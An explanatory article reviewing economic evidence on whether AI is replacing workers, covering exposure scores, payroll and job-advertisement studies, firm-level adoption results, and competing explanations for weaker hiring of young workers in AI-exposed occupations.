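If AI already does the work of the people companies lay off, jobs should be disappearing fastest in the occupations where AI is most useful. Researchers can check this in payroll records, job advertisements and company accounts without relying on executives' explanations. They have found no mass replacement so far, but there is fairly good evidence that companies are hiring fewer young people for the jobs AI can do best.

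### How researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In a widely used method published in 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software:

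exposure = (tasks AI alone could speed up + ½ × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 in the first group and 6 in the second, scores (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55. Software development and customer support score high, while cleaning and construction score low. Researchers often sort occupations into five groups by score and compare employment across them.

A high score does not mean AI will replace people, since an employer can use the time saved to produce more. The score is also the same for everyone in an occupation, whether or not their employer uses AI. Anthropic's Economic Index adds detail by estimating how often people use Claude, the company's AI model, for each task, and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model.

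### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing clerks on a large scale, clerks would make up a shrinking share of all workers. One can measure such shifts across the whole economy as:

change in mix = ½ × Σ |share of workers now − share before|

Suppose clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8%, while nurses rise from 5% to 6% and electricians from 4% to 5%. The mix of occupations changes by ½ × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2%, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

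The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, compares how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived (Workplace Insight, *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*). By early 2026 the mix had changed, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*). People who had lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer than before.

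A later edition, with data to March 2026, found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that the early changes were somewhat sharper than those with computers or the internet, but broadly similar.

If millions of office workers lost their jobs, it would probably show up in these measures. A problem that affected only people new to the workforce might not, because first-time job seekers have no previous occupation to classify them by.

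### Would replacement show up in productivity?

Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster. It found that productivity growth had recently slowed instead, and concluded that companies' use of AI was still mostly experimental (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*).

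The logic is sound, but only very large effects would be visible. If AI replaces a share x of all workers and total output stays the same, output per remaining worker rises by x / (1 − x). The table uses this formula for the roughly 160 million employees on American payrolls.

| Workers replaced in a year | Share of employees | Rise in output per remaining worker |
|---|---|---|
| 142,393 (all AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2026) | 0.09% | 0.09% |
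| 500,000 | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 1.6 million | 1% | 1.0% |
| 8 million | 5% | 5.3% |

Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point from year to year for other reasons, so only the rise in the last row would be unmistakable. If the displaced workers find less productive jobs elsewhere, productivity would rise even less. Oxford's argument is therefore good evidence that AI had not replaced many millions of people by early 2026. But all the announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI could really have been caused by it without visibly affecting national productivity. Gains can also take years to appear, as the J-curve predicts and Oxford acknowledged.

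Faster productivity growth would not prove that AI is replacing workers either. In the example at the start, a company that cuts a fifth of its staff and one that keeps everyone and produces 25% more both raise output per worker by 25%. Laying off idle staff also raises it, without any AI. The economist Jason Furman reportedly puts growth in American output per hour at about 2.8% since 2023, faster than before. If that is right, Oxford's premise no longer holds for the United States, but it remains unclear how much of the gain came from AI, let alone from replacing people with it.

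### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow a fixed group of companies, which together employed 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026.

They found that employment at these companies rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). This gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older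 workers.

This is compatible with the Yale findings because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points in their employment growth is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21) over three and a half years.

Young workers' employment grew more slowly where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, by about 10 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use. There was no such pattern for young workers where people mostly work alongside AI, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this difference.

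The 19% figure probably overstates the national effect, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points and could have been zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, so the finding looks much firmer for those sectors than for the economy as a whole. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the survey changed how it weights its respondents.

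Two papers from September 2026 report results that seem to conflict about recent graduates. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 when they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed did not change the result.

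Both results could be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at recent graduates as a whole, while the Census result concerns the most exposed graduates. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed but earns less, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The monthly survey Fairlie and Wu used is also small enough to miss a modest effect.

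### Jobs that companies never filled

The shortfall among young workers came from less hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after 2022, young people in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that this likelihood fell at least as much for them as for those in the least exposed occupations. Layoffs would have raised that likelihood. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

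In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, reported a similar pattern on a larger scale. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report attributes the gap to people "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

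The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. The gap would disappear if white-collar employment growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend even without AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, a figure that does not depend on a forecast, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the fall began when AI tools could do far less than they can now, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of it.

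Slower hiring can shrink a workforce without any announcement. If 135 people leave a company of 1,000 in a normal year and managers replace only 85, the company ends the year with 950 people without having paid severance, filed a layoff notice or added to Challenger's count.

The people affected are also hard to count. Unlike a laid-off worker, who can name the employer and the date, a graduate whom nobody hired cannot tell which company would have offered a job without AI.

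### Did companies that adopted AI grow or shrink?

Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment from 535 million employee résumés and found that companies that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value between 2010 and 2018. Growing companies can more easily afford AI, so the researchers used companies' closeness to universities with AI talent to isolate the effect of the investment. The growth came from new products, and sales per worker did not rise. These companies used AI to expand, but most of that AI was different from today's coding assistants and support agents.

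Data since then show less expansion. Rice and Guerrini (2026) presented results from *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* at a Bank of Finland conference in June. They used a language model to search 340,361 investor calls for evidence that a company was actually using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it gave such evidence in two consecutive quarters, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never did. The table shows how adopters' yearly growth differed from that of their matches. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

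| Difference in yearly growth, percentage points | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 | −0.7* |
| Revenue | −1.8* | +0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4* | +1.6 |

Companies that adopted AI have therefore grown their workforces more slowly since ChatGPT's release, but have not necessarily shrunk them. For example, a company of 1,000 people that would otherwise have grown by 3% a year would have 1,071 employees after three years instead of 1,093.

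Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT was released. Their employment figures support this only weakly, because the difference between −0.3 and −0.7 is well within the margin of error. Revenue per employee changed more, from a clear loss to a probable gain, which is harder to dismiss as chance and also fits the J-curve.

Across the whole period, hiring slowed most clearly at medium-sized adopters, whose employment growth fell by 1.9 points. The largest third showed no clear effect, so the layoffs at Amazon and Meta may not be typical of large companies that use AI. Medium-sized adopters were also the only group whose debt clearly rose relative to their assets. This would make sense if companies with less money to spare were limiting hiring while they paid for AI, but Rice and Guerrini did not test that explanation.

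Evidence from investor calls can also mislead, because a company that plans to cut costs may start talking about AI at the same time to make the cuts sound better. Its employment growth would then slow after it appeared to adopt AI, even if the tools had replaced nobody. Matching companies on past results cannot remove this problem, because last year's accounts do not show outsiders a restructuring plan.

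Wei Cai of Columbia Business School and colleagues studied job advertisements, which respond faster than headcount. Weekly postings at the companies most exposed to ChatGPT fell by as much as 18.9% after its release, according to the school's *Mixed Signals* (2026). Most of the decline was in postings for junior analysts, administrators and other entry-level office workers, while demand rose for senior technical staff and managers.

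Companies in a stronger financial position, and those with more technically skilled staff, cut junior hiring the most. This fits poorly with the theory that companies under financial strain are the ones that use AI to save on staff. It fits better with AI being most useful where a company already has the money and skills to use it, or with pressure from shareholders, which even rich companies face.

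### Interest rates, over-hiring and the tax rule

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring, and the tax rule on software development had just taken effect. All three could have reduced the hiring of young programmers and office workers, so a fall that begins in late 2022 does not by itself show that AI caused it.

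Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations most thoroughly. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusted for other features of those occupations. The columns cover two overlapping groups of companies.

| Adjusted for | Gap at companies tracked since 2018, percentage points | Gap at companies tracked since 2021, percentage points |
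|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

**Interest rates** make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and other office-based employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Gormsen and Huber found, however, that companies can take years to adjust their hurdle rates, which weakens that argument.

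Over-hiring in the technology industry cannot explain the result alone. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap essentially unchanged, and excluding technology companies makes it only slightly smaller. Young people in jobs exposed to AI also made relative gains outside the technology industry during the pandemic, partly because office work was better protected. But those gains had disappeared by November 2022, so a simple return to normal would not explain why the decline continued for more than three years after that.

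**The tax rule** mainly affected companies that develop software, so the same exclusions are evidence against it as an explanation for the gap. The gap also kept widening in the year after Congress reversed the rule for domestic research.

Education is the most serious remaining problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Employers may have become less keen on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic or a surplus of graduates. Oxford Economics thinks the surplus is the more likely cause. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs that need no degree show a similar decline, which suggests education is not the whole explanation.

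The role of remote work is also unsettled. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Other government data partly support an effect of AI. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, found less early-career hiring in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some of the trends may have started earlier.

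The other studies rule out fewer alternative explanations. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap they found. Rice and Guerrini still find slower employment growth after leaving out American technology companies, but say this does not fully separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates and general cost-cutting. In the Columbia study, job advertisements began to fall at the same time as these other pressures began.

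### Why beginners may lose out first

AI and cost pressure could also combine to discourage companies from hiring beginners, because hiring a beginner is a long-term investment. Suppose a graduate costs a company $100,000 a year and produces work worth $80,000 in the first year, $100,000 in the second and $120,000 in each of the next two, then leaves. If an AI tool can cheaply do some of the routine work, the graduate's first year may be worth only $70,000.

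| Net present value of hiring the graduate | Discount rate of 8% | Discount rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | +$12,100 | +$4,600 |
| With AI | +$2,800 | −$3,800 |

In this example, a company hires the graduate unless it is impatient and also has AI. Either factor would have much less effect on the hiring of an experienced worker who is productive from the start.

This would explain why young people's employment fell in exposed occupations while it grew elsewhere, a difference that impatience alone would not easily explain. AI could produce the same pattern at patient companies if it reduced the value of beginners' work enough. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether junior hiring in exposed jobs fell further at companies that had high hurdle rates or narrowly missed earnings forecasts. None of these studies makes that comparison.
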